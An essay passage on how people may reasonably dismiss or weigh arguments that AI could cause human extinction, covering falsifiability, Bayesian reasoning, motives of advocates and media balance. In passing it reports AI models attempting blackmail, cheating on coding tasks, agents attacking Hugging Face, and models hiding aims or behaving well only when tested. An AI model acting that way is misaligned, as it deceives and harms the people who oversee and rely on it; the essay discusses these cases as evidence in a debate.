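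Fantl replies that she could just as well reason that the argument naturally looks convincing to her because she doesn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. He adds that people can know without any training in ethics that certain acts are horribly wrong. But he concedes that if she learns that an expert also failed to find a flaw, she may no longer know that the argument is misleading.

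This concession brings Fantl close to his critics. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had described a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet an argument against it that neither can fault. According to the reviewer, the expert loses her knowledge, and it would be absurd for the novice to see this and keep hers. If Fantl accepts that, a novice's right to ignore an argument depends heavily on what she can reasonably assume about the experts.

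Ballantyne also worries that people can't always tell whether they know something or only think they do. Fantl points out that many true principles are dangerous in this way. For example, nobody will die when someone pulls the trigger of an empty gun, but people do kill others because they wrongly believe a gun is empty. He says that he isn't offering a complete guide to when to dismiss arguments. That is a fair defence of his principle, but a flat-earther and an astronomer could invoke the principle with equal confidence. Someone deciding whether she may dismiss an argument still has to ask where her supposed knowledge comes from.

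### Talking to someone who won't persuade you

Fantl's doubts about closed-minded engagement are mostly moral. Someone who admits that nothing will change her mind is likely to alienate the people she is talking to, and if she hides it, she deceives them. He makes exceptions for cases such as correcting a simple error or objecting to demeaning speech.

Miriam McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful. She imagines a good friend who loses his job, spends months stuck at home on social media, and starts to believe parts of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping elites. She doesn't intend to adopt his belief, but she could still listen, try to understand what drew him to it, and hope that he comes to see it differently. She compares this with helping someone who is afraid or angry. People don't tell an angry friend everything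 they think about his anger, and this tact isn't deception.

Fantl answers that the friend thinks he has discovered an amazing truth and wants to go through the evidence point by point, not to be counselled. If she nods along as though he might convince her, she hides the fact that he won't, which would make him less willing to talk. Fantl compares her with an estate agent who doesn't tell buyers that the sellers are avowed Nazis. Fantl accepts that some people have the charisma to announce that a discussion is going nowhere and then have it anyway, but says he has never managed it.

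He may be right about that friend, but in a public argument the listeners matter as well as the opponent. A sceptic can say at the start of a debate on AI extinction that she doesn't expect to change her mind, and still give the audience good reasons.

### When every clever argument is convincing

Scott Alexander now defends the extinction claim against Pinker, but in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) he defended people who ignore clever arguments. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, an author of pseudohistory, who seemed obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and then the replies to them, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

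He escaped by reading other cranks, many of whom were equally persuasive but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors and stop listening to anyone else on the subject.

Alexander calls this attitude *epistemic learned helplessness*. A false argument about the Bronze Age is as likely to convince him as a true one, so the ratio in the calculation above is 1, and being convinced gives him no evidence that the argument is true. He only needs to know how bad he is at judging such arguments, whereas on Fantl's account he would need to know that the particular crank is wrong. Alexander thinks most people are right to behave like this most of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

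He also admits that distrusting arguments has a drawback. People who never learn to do so are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, he writes, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

An early commenter on the essay objected that checking strange claims often isn't very hard. When she was confused about strong AI, she read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who did AI research, and formed a rough picture that she trusted. Another reader replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as self-aware and thought global warming was a hoax. Both have a point, and people's own records are probably the best guide to which of the two they should listen to. People who have often been talked into things and regretted it should distrust the feeling of being convinced.

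This advice doesn't favour either side of the dispute over extinction. Someone who discounts Yudkowsky's persuasiveness should also discount Pinker's and Marcus's. She then keeps her earlier credence, and nothing in Alexander's essay guarantees that it was low. If she started at 1%, like the amateur in the example, she stays near 1%, which many people would consider a non-negligible chance of everyone dying. Alexander could rely on historians who agreed with one another, but an outsider to the AI dispute has no such group.

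### The planet that was due in 2012

Many people came to fear that a planet called Nibiru would hit the Earth on 21 December 2012. According to NASA's *Beyond 2012*, believers first expected the catastrophe in May 2003. When nothing happened, they moved the date to the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar. *It Will Be Okay*, an article from the time, cites a poll in which 10% of people around the world worried that the world would end that day.

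NASA answered that if a planet were about to hit the Earth, astronomers would have been tracking it for at least a decade, and anyone could have seen it with the naked eye. There was no such planet in the sky. In *Nibiru and Doomsday 2012*, the NASA scientist Morrison (2009) had already answered the twenty questions that the public most often sent to the agency. He also addressed stray pieces of supposed evidence, explaining in Astronomy Beat (2009), for example, that the "mystery objects" in an infrared survey of the sky had turned out to be mostly distant galaxies and that none was a planet.

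NASA was so sure the world would not end that it released its video "Why the World Didn't End Yesterday" on 11 December, ten days early, as ABC News' *Not Happening* (2012) reported. Its scientists gave their reasons even though nobody could have thought they were open to persuasion. This closed-minded engagement deceived no one, which supports McCormick. However, people who write to NASA for reassurance are easier to talk to than a friend who has just joined QAnon.

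A person with no training could dismiss the collision without refuting anything believers said about Sumerian astronomy. If the claim had been true, a bright new object would have appeared in the sky. Amateur astronomers all over the world could look for it, so she didn't have to trust NASA.

### What could show that the extinction claim is false?

A sceptic can dismiss the extinction claim in Fantl's way only if they know it is false. The claim is that the chance of extinction is non-negligible, so they have to know that the chance is negligible. Feeling sure that AI won't kill everyone is not enough, because someone can be confident that their house won't burn down this year and still think fire is worth insuring against.

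She can't find this out as people did in 2012. The September warnings were about future systems, so if she examines today's chatbots and finds that they can't kill everybody, she has found what Coxon expected. (She can dismiss unread a video which claims that today's chatbots will kill everyone by Christmas, but few informed people believe that.)

Common sense is one possible source of knowledge. Kaplan's comparison of AI extinction with hostile aliens landing tomorrow suggests that he finds the idea plainly absurd. But Ballantyne's objection applies fully here. People's sense of what machines can do comes from experience with machines less capable than people, and lately even professionals have misjudged it, as Pinker admits he did. Common sense is more reliable about some of the details. Most people know how hard humans fight to survive and how often complicated equipment breaks down. This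 gives them grounds to doubt that killing everyone would be easy, but not to conclude that the chance is negligible.

The record of failed doomsday predictions is a more impressive reason for doubt. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist says he is a little sceptical about AI because he remembers practising for nuclear war under a school desk, then hearing about nuclear winter, and later hearing that climate change would wipe everyone out. But not all of these predictions have failed. Scientists warned that nuclear winter would follow a nuclear war, and nobody has fought one since. The warning in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is also conditional.

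Suppose that people have made a hundred predictions of human extinction, each as credible as the present one, and that all of them failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time if it has never happened in *n* trials and one knows nothing else about it:

1 / (n + 2) = 1 / 102 ≈ 1%

With a thousand failures the figure would be about 0.1%, so even a long run of failures doesn't by itself make the chance negligible. The run is also weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be around to record a success, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued in the collider dispute.

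The hundred predictions were not equally credible. We can learn very little about AI from Nibiru's failure to arrive, because nobody ever had good evidence for Nibiru. The record is also mixed if we include warnings about smaller disasters. For example, doctors who objected in the 1920s to putting lead in petrol were right. The failures do show that sincere, intelligent people often become convinced that the end is near, so their sincerity shouldn't count for much. The columnist similarly says the failures don't justify casually dismissing the new warning, but he wants the scientists to be much more specific about why they are afraid.

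Expert consensus would be the best reason to reject the argument without finding its flaw, since it lets ordinary readers ignore articles that deny the harm of smoking. But AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey did not agree that the danger of extinction is negligible, so a layperson can't say that experts know the argument's conclusion is false.

Believers can't simply appeal to experts either. Suppose that the case for AI risk comes in five stages, that 1,000 people hear the first, and that at each stage 30% of those still listening give up unconvinced. About 168 people reach the end:

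1,000 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 168

Most of the people who know the whole argument will then believe it, even though more than four-fifths of its audience left. Those who left will have objected to different steps, so whichever step a sceptic rejects, a believer will notice that most listeners accepted it. This could make a bad argument look very secure. It is also a reason to be cautious about Gowers's upper layers of debate, since the people who reach them may mostly be those who were convinced by the lower layers. Astronomers' views on Nibiru are better evidence, because hardly any of them took up astronomy because of it.

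A specialist may have a better reason than any of these. Perhaps she has studied machine planning for twenty years and is sure that machines will never plan well enough to threaten anyone. But then she rejects a particular premise and can say why, so she isn't dismissing an argument whose flaw she can't find.

### "I haven't looked at it" and "It's nonsense"

A nurse comes home from a night shift to find that her brother has sent her a three-hour video about AI extinction risk. She can decline to watch it without knowing that its conclusion is false. Having better uses for three hours is reason enough, and so is doubting that she could tell a good argument about AI from a bad one. If he asks what she thinks, she can say that she hasn't watched it.

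She needs much more if she tells her colleagues that the argument is nonsense, because they will assume that she has found a flaw in it or is relying on someone who has. To justify the remark, she would have to identify a bad step in a version that informed people hold, or point to something her colleagues could check that shows the conclusion to be false. Saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence would not be enough, because that is a complaint about missing support. It would be honest to say "I can't refute it, but I don't trust my own judgement about arguments like this", though her colleagues would learn only about her from that, not about AI.

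Some people can't decline so easily. A minister responsible for AI policy will make decisions that depend on the answer, whether or not she has time for the argument. If she knows she is easily persuaded, she should get people with different views to check the argument rather than rely on her own reaction to whoever briefed her last.

Believers sometimes complain that a sceptic hasn't answered their argument. Fantl thinks this complaint gives the sceptic no reason to become less confident, because she may know she is right without answering it. To give her a reason, believers would have to show that she doesn't know what she claims to know. Believers in Nibiru could never have shown this about anyone who had looked at the sky. Someone worried about AI can begin by asking the sceptic how she knows the chance of extinction is negligible.

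## Whether untestable claims and interested advocates can be set aside

Many critics of the September warnings said that nobody can test the claim of extinction risk, that it needs far stronger evidence than anyone has produced, or that the people making it stand to profit. These critics never claimed to know that the chance of extinction is negligible, but if any of their objections is good enough, a sceptic can set the argument aside without working out which premise fails.

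### Forecasts or prophecies?

Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers who looked for routes to extinction in 2025, thinks people wrongly present predictions of extinction by AI as quantitative forecasts. In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times columnist, he says they are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on crucial assumptions that nobody can test. The Romanian news service Mediafax, citing *Nature*, reports that he sees a risk that the discussion will come to resemble one about faith. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't turn into religious arguments.

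A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show that it is false. The philosopher Karl Popper thought falsifiability distinguished scientific theories from other theories. He complained that psychoanalysts could explain why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it as easily as why another dies trying to save the child. Their theory fitted anything people did, so no observation of human behavior could count against it.

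The extinction claim seems to do badly by this standard. Suppose someone now thinks it equally likely that the right figure for the next ten years is 10% or 0.1%. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. Her credence in the higher figure should now be

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

so a decade of waiting has taken her from 50% to 47%. If the worst happens instead, nobody will be there to mark the forecast. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to hold forecasters to account, which is to set a deadline and wait, doesn't work well when they predict the death of all humans.

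A single outcome can't refute a 10% forecast of anything, including rain. Weather forecasters can show they are reliable only because they make thousands of forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is easier to refute, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence by present methods and people survived. That makes it falsifiable in Popper's sense, although testing it might kill everyone.

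Like a forecast of human extinction from AI, a toxicologist's claim that a spoonful of a new compound would kill an adult can't be safely tested. Her claim isn't treated as prophecy, because she can measure what the compound does to cells and rats. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, similarly argues that AI researchers can investigate mechanisms and test components, and that anyone making a credible forecast should explain which observations would change it.

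Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and author of *Prophecy* (2026), is sceptical of the estimates because they differ so widely. She writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". As The Irish Times reports, she compares nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 with superforecasters who put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%.

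Part of that gap is because the two groups were predicting different things. A disaster in 2150 that killed 60% of humanity would count for the first group but not for the second. Even when people answer the same question, widely scattered answers show only that most of them are wrong. If one surveyor values a house at £200,000 and another at £900,000, at least one of them is unreliable, but the house isn't necessarily worthless. Véliz adds that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but she needs another reason to think so, because cluelessness gives no more reason to believe 0.38% than 30.5%.

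### What would anyone have to see?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most detailed charge of untestability. They founded Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate human work, and they open the paper by saying that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. They would presumably lose their business if governments stopped advanced AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

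Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about existing AI systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives AI systems alien aims that mostly happen to coincide with being helpful. As evidence, they list cases of bad behaviour, such as one Claude model attempting blackmail and another cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. By that reasoning, they say, one could suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison everyone.

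Probability theory sets a limit here. If bad behaviour would raise someone's credence in hidden aims, good behaviour has to lower it. Suppose she has a credence of 20% that a model has dangerous hidden aims. She thinks a test would catch such a model misbehaving half the time, and would catch a harmless but clumsy one misbehaving one time in ten. After the test, her credence should be one of these:

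If it misbehaves: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

If it behaves: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%

Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat bad behaviour as much stronger evidence than good behaviour, but they can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. Millions of friendly conversations should count as some evidence that a model has good aims, unless the model can hide its aims every time, in which case a thousand good performances would be no more informative than one. Such a model could exist. But someone who explains all good behaviour this way is reasoning like the psychoanalysts Popper criticised, who he said could fit any behaviour to their theories.

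Barnett and colleagues' own theory, that AI systems have human-like drives, is no easier to refute. People have lied, cheated, flattered and murdered, so nearly anything an AI system did wrong would fit it. The comparison with cookies also depends on long experience that colleagues almost never poison people, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

Several premises of the extinction argument have consequences that people could observe within a few years. The table gives examples for three.

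| Premise | What would raise confidence in it | What would lower confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will far exceed human ability | AI systems build better successors with less human help each year, and progress speeds up | Companies spend more and more on computing power for several years and get little improvement |
| Their goals will conflict with human survival | Models obey the rules when they can tell that it is a test and break them when they can't, even after retraining | Researchers plant secret aims in models, and colleagues who don't know what to look for reliably find them |
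| They will be able to overcome human resistance | In supervised exercises, AI agents keep control of a network while professionals try to evict them, or persuade suppliers to send restricted laboratory materials | Agents keep failing these exercises even as they improve at everything else |

The exercise with suppliers would test a claim by Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Scripps News that plans for chemical weapons are openly available online, yet the weapons are rare because laws and supply controls work. None of these observations would prove what a superintelligence would do. But if several of them counted against a worried person's view and her confidence didn't change, Vermeer could fairly call her a prophet.

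Few of the people who gave the September warnings said what would change their minds. Coxon wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Soares thinks the exact route doesn't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods humans can't imagine. This is reasonable for the last step, since one can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves, but people who give such warnings should still make predictions about the earlier steps.

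Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has made claims that are easier to test. He worked on two scenarios, "AI 2027" and "AI 2040", whose early stages readers can compare with events. Yet when a reporter asked whether he had any doubts that the present path leads to superintelligence, he answered that it was going to happen unless people took deliberate steps to stop it. Amodei warned that a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months, but since he said only that it *could* happen, he won't have been wrong if it doesn't.

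Predictions of doom can be much more testable than this. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares today's AI forecasters with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and with the computer modellers who followed him. Recht thinks charts and simulations give such forecasts an "illusory objectivity". But Ehrlich said what would happen and when, so everyone could see that he was wrong.

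Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is involved in a project that might do something similar for AI. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, as Harford describes it, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters as the years pass. If those disasters are more frequent than forecast, that will be a reason to distrust the low figures for the large ones, though a weak one, because disasters that kill thousands may have different causes from one that kills everyone.

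Sceptics should also say what evidence would change their minds. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* makes a start by asking what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat. But that evidence is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the probability estimates, concede in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

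### How extraordinary is the claim?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the Homeland Security Newswire commentator applies to AI. One can state the rule exactly:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The expert and the amateur who found no flaw in an argument adjusted their odds this way. The *prior odds* are the odds they started with, and the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An extraordinary claim has very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio.

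Say that someone's prior odds are 1 to 999 that AI will kill everyone this century, which is a probability of 0.1%. She then finds evidence that is a hundred times as likely if this is going to happen as if it isn't:

1/999 × 100 ≈ 0.100, which is a probability of 0.100 / 1.100 ≈ 9%

The same arithmetic applies to tests for rare diseases. In a group of 100,000 people, 100 have a disease. A test detects 90 of them but also gives a positive result for about 900 of the healthy people. Only 90 of the 990 people who test positive, or about 9%, have the disease. A patient who tests positive is therefore probably healthy, but a sensible doctor would still test her again before sending her home.

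Under the rule, people who are nearly certain of extinction need very strong evidence. To reach 95% from prior odds of 1 to 999, they would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. The claim that the risk is non-negligible needs much less evidence, because a 9% chance of everyone dying is plainly non-negligible, even though AI probably won't cause extinction in this example.

The formula does not include the number of people who would die, so the commentator is right that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of how probable it is.

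The result depends heavily on the prior. With prior odds of 1 to 999,999, the evidence raises the probability to only 0.01%, but with odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence raises it to about 50%. Two people could agree about every piece of evidence and still be this far apart, so they would have to argue about their priors, like Ana and Ben. As Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their original essay, every method of estimating a probability requires both sides to share unprovable assumptions.

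A believer can also use Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, by arguing that it is extraordinary to claim people will keep control of machines far more intelligent than they are. If such machines arrive, people will either keep control or not, so the two outcomes can't both start out very improbable. To decide which one does, the sceptic and the believer have to discuss the premises the sceptic hoped to avoid, including what training does to an AI system's aims and how hard people would be to overpower.

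They can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A sceptic may think that careless testing would have led to the July attack on Hugging Face whether or not AI is ever going to kill everyone. In that case the ratio is about 1, and the attack is no evidence either way. A believer might put the ratio at 2. Seven independent pieces of evidence of that strength would give a combined ratio of 2⁷, or 128, but seven incidents at companies that train their models in similar ways are not independent. The believer also cannot count the attack twice, by choosing a higher prior because of it and then multiplying that prior by its ratio.

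### Who gains from the story

Philip Ball, a British science writer, argues in Prospect that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. In his view, the companies exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a public culture that is bad at questioning technologists. He says they also cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and that the danger flatters these men because it seems to result from their genius. The summary of another of his articles, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

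Others have explained how fear of AI might make money. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, wrote that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology that can destroy the world must be worth a lot. Guerrero-Saade thinks the arguments help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic was then weeks away from a public share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

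Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, replies that if the warnings are a marketing attempt, "it's a massive failure", because politicians have used them to call for hearings and pauses when the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations. His argument has some support. Mediafax reports that in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes the founders of AI companies as baffled that people have taken their warnings at face value.

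Kantrowitz shows that the warnings have hurt the companies, but that doesn't show they weren't meant as advertising. If the founders really are baffled, that suggests they misjudged the effect. However, the history of the idea is a problem for Ball. He acknowledges that the warnings are old and that Bostrom published a book of them in 2014. Turing and Wiener gave theirs before there was an AI industry. The companies may well have helped to put the story on television, but they didn't invent it. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence, so they are unlikely to be promoting companies that are trying to build one.

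Claims about motive can be hard to test too. *Nature* thought doomsday talk weakened the case for regulation, whereas Ng thinks companies have used it to press for heavy regulation of their competitors. Both could be right about different companies or different rules. But if a critic takes both weaker and stricter regulation as proof of the companies' cunning, neither outcome can count against the critic's theory. The Los Angeles Times columnist is more careful about a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors of existential risks, and doesn't claim to know whether the company was being prudent, "doom-bragging", or trying to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

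### Testimony and argument

A roofer knocks on a door and tells the owner that her roof will leak this winter. He wants the job, so his word alone is weak evidence. Then he points out three missing slates. The owner can see the gap from the pavement, so she can confirm that they are missing regardless of his motive.

The roofer's first remark is *testimony*, which means he is asking her to believe something because he says so. When he points to the missing slates, he is giving her an *argument*, because she can check his premise herself. His motive is a good reason to discount the testimony, but it doesn't affect whether the slates are missing.

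Taken alone, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is testimony. Suppose a safety researcher would give such a figure 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the figure should raise a listener's credence somewhat. Now suppose the researcher's employer profits from alarm, so he would give the figure 60% of the time in either case. The ratio falls to 1, and the listener should leave her credence where it was. People who say "well, he would say that" often talk as if she should instead think AI is safer than she did before he spoke.

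A probability needs reasons to support it, and one can ask for them without suspecting the forecaster's motives. In their repost, Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't think forecasters intend to mislead. But they point out that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

Much of the case for extinction risk consists of arguments, such as believers' claim that developers train a system until it behaves well but can't reliably tell what aims it has ended up with. Outside researchers can test this claim on models that anyone may download. Even if Anthropic makes money when people believe the claim, that doesn't affect whether it is true. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of its source the *genetic fallacy*. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a friend tells the blogger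 that strange talk from the AI world doesn't make the risks unreal. The blogger agrees, but is unsure who the reliable narrators would be.

Motives still matter when someone gives an argument, because people with an interest in the conclusion choose which premises to present. A roofer who wants the job, for example, may not mention that there is a waterproof layer under the slates. Listeners should look for what the speaker left out, preferably with help from someone who gains nothing either way.

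Outsiders also can't check every premise. When a company reports what an unreleased model did in its own tests, readers have to take its word. The Homeland Security Newswire commentator thinks this gives technical experts a particular responsibility when they talk about catastrophe. According to Mediafax, Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inspect its safety practices from inside the company. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two intend to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The company's claims would be easier to trust if the evaluators could publish what they found, though less so if they depended on Anthropic for their budget.

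Critics have interests too. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize gain if people stop worrying about AI, so their assurance alone that it is safe would be weak evidence. But they say that Yudkowsky and Soares's main chapter on misalignment consists largely of invented stories and presents almost no experiments. Anyone with the book can check that, and its truth doesn't depend on Mechanize's business. They also point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, which people who have used them can judge for themselves.

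Ng has founded AI companies. Véliz has a book to sell about the dangers of prophecy. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a book to sell, and it contains a prophecy. People who resign in protest can benefit too. Kantrowitz mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, but he adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

It is often hard to tell which conclusion a person's interests favor. Guerrero-Saade works for SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm that might profit from fear of AI, and advises OpenAI, which might profit from calm. He says the arguments for extinction risk don't hold up. Discounting his testimony because of either affiliation doesn't show whether he is right. A listener would learn more by asking him which premise he rejects and why.

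## Presenting a disputed case in public without endorsing it

A broadcaster can partly endorse a claim without saying anything in its favour. A television presenter could interview Jacob Coxon about human extinction, only ask questions, and assert nothing about AI herself. Many viewers would still conclude that his claims have some merit, because a serious programme chose him as a guest.

### What an invitation tells the audience

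In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) discusses *no-platforming*, the practice of refusing someone a place to speak because of their views. He argues that an invitation to speak is higher-order evidence. It suggests that the speaker is competent and sincere, and so that people should give her opinion some weight, but it doesn't bear on whether her claim is true.

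The strength of this evidence depends on how selective and how prestigious the host is. A speaker at Hyde Park Corner has chosen himself, so speaking there adds nothing to his credibility. Levy's other example is *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary which claimed that root-canal treatment causes cancer. Anyone can post a video on YouTube, so appearing there would have added little to the film's credibility. Netflix and Amazon choose what they offer, though not very strictly, so by carrying the film they gave it a little credibility, but much less than a university gives a speaker.

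Levy thinks this sort of evidence is very hard to undo. If a university invites a speaker who denies climate change, someone in the audience can refute his arguments, but the university will still have judged him worth hearing. To discount that judgment, the audience would have to learn something about the invitation itself, for example, that the speaker is the dean's cousin or has just given the university a lot of money. Levy concludes that a host with good grounds for thinking a view false has a reason not to invite its advocates, and that this reason is sometimes decisive.

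Veber (2021) replies in *The Epistemology of No Platforming* that an invitation only implies that a speaker is credible, and that a host can cancel this implication by explaining why it invited him. In 2002, as a prank, a student group invited Gene Ray, who called himself the wisest man on Earth, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to defend his "Time Cube" theory. Anyone who looks up the theory soon stops taking the venue as a sign of his credibility. Universities also invite athletes and celebrities simply to attract an audience.

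Refusing to host a speaker also sends a signal. Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, point out that when a university excludes critics of views that most of its staff hold, outsiders have a reason to trust its conclusions less. Levy has to weigh this loss of trust against the harm he describes, and they think he hasn't done so. He accepts that a speaker can use a refusal as publicity, but adds that creationists have sought debates with famous scientists just so they could say they took part.

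Veber is right that an explanation helps, but someone who sees only a thirty-second clip of an interview, or a name on a poster, gets the implication without the explanation.

Levy's argument for refusing a platform doesn't apply well to the extinction claim. It concerns views that the host knows, or has good reason to think, are false. When a commenter asked him about cases where the evidence is the very thing in dispute, he answered that nobody has to reopen a question merely because someone is questioning it. That is a good answer about evolution, but hardly any broadcaster is in a position to say that the chance of extinction is known to be negligible. (*Not up for debate* argues that even this isn't the end of the matter, since there can be some reason to refuse a platform when a question is unsettled and some reason to grant one when it is settled.)

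His account is more useful for explaining how an interview can mislead people even when the guest deserves the invitation. An invitation suggests that the guest is credible in general, even if his expertise is narrow. Marcus made roughly this complaint about the television coverage in September 2026. He wrote that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, that Coxon was in a position to speak to only some of it, and that "the media too rarely distinguishes".

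Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, and Marcus valued that testimony. A forecast of extinction also depends on how governments and armies would respond to a hostile machine, and Marcus doubts that people at AI companies know much about that. An interviewer could separate the testimony from the forecast by asking Coxon what his colleagues had told him, and then how he thinks the disaster would happen and why he thinks so. Viewers could treat the first answer as a witness statement and judge the second as an argument. The interviewer could also tell them that the programme invited Coxon because so many people had read his thread, which is a good reason to interview someone but isn't evidence about AI.

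News organisations can endorse the sceptical side just as easily. Price quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who thought the talk of extinction sounded more like religion than research. The newspaper attributed the comparison with religion to the critics, but it used "purely hypothetical" in its own voice, which takes a position on how much the arguments are worth.

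### When equal time misleads

Reporters who can't settle a dispute usually quote both sides. Terzian, in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, describes how this can turn into *false balance*, in which a report wrongly portrays the sides as "epistemic equals", meaning that they have equally good claims to be believed.

The standard example is the coverage of global warming. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, reported on it between 1988 and 2002. According to Space Daily, the study covered 636 articles, and Max Boykoff described the result as "'balanced' coverage of a very unbalanced issue". Scientists broadly agreed that the planet was warming and that people were largely responsible, but the newspapers gave a few sceptics so much space that readers could easily have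 thought otherwise. According to ScienceBlog, in 1989 and 1990 government officials, who drew on the sceptics' claims, overtook scientists as the source these newspapers cited most often.

The study also found that 78% of the articles were balanced about what to do, covering both cautious and urgent proposals, and both voluntary and compulsory ones. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had a false balance problem but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. I think this objection is right about the 78%. A climate scientist can measure how fast the planet is warming, but her measurements don't show whether a tax is better than a ban, so a newspaper that reports several proposals isn't necessarily misrepresenting the science.

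Boykoff and Boykoff could show that the coverage was skewed because there was a scientific consensus to compare it with. There is no such consensus on how likely AI is to kill everyone, so a programme that gives Hubinger and Marcus ten minutes each doesn't contradict what experts agree on.

A televised debate could also mislead viewers by suggesting that experts fall into two camps. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment between 1% and 25%. Producers have little reason to invite a researcher who says "probably not, but I'm not comfortable with it", because the debate would be dull, though her view may be more typical than either guest's.

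Inkstain's distinction suggests separating the argument's claims before deciding which ones need balance. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger thinks present models are likely to kill everyone. It would be false balance to bring in a guest to deny the attack, or to frighten viewers by saying that present models are likely to kill everyone. Whether a superintelligence would have deadly aims is genuinely disputed, so a programme should report both sides. The dispute over whether to pause AI development is about policy, and someone could take either side without changing her mind about the risk.

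#### Gerken's proposal

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken starts from two rules that journalists try to follow. The first is to report opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them. The second is to report the most reliably supported hypotheses and leave out those without reliable support. The rules conflict whenever one side has much better evidence. Gerken thinks both are faulty, because the first would give creationism the same standing as biology, and the second would stop journalists from reporting a promising new hypothesis before scientists had tested it.

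He replaces them with the rule that, where feasible, reporters should present opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the nature and strength of the scientific justification for each, or the lack of any. They don't have to mention every view. Reporters writing about plate tectonics can ignore the view that the Earth is flat, but if they mention it, they should make clear that it has no scientific support.

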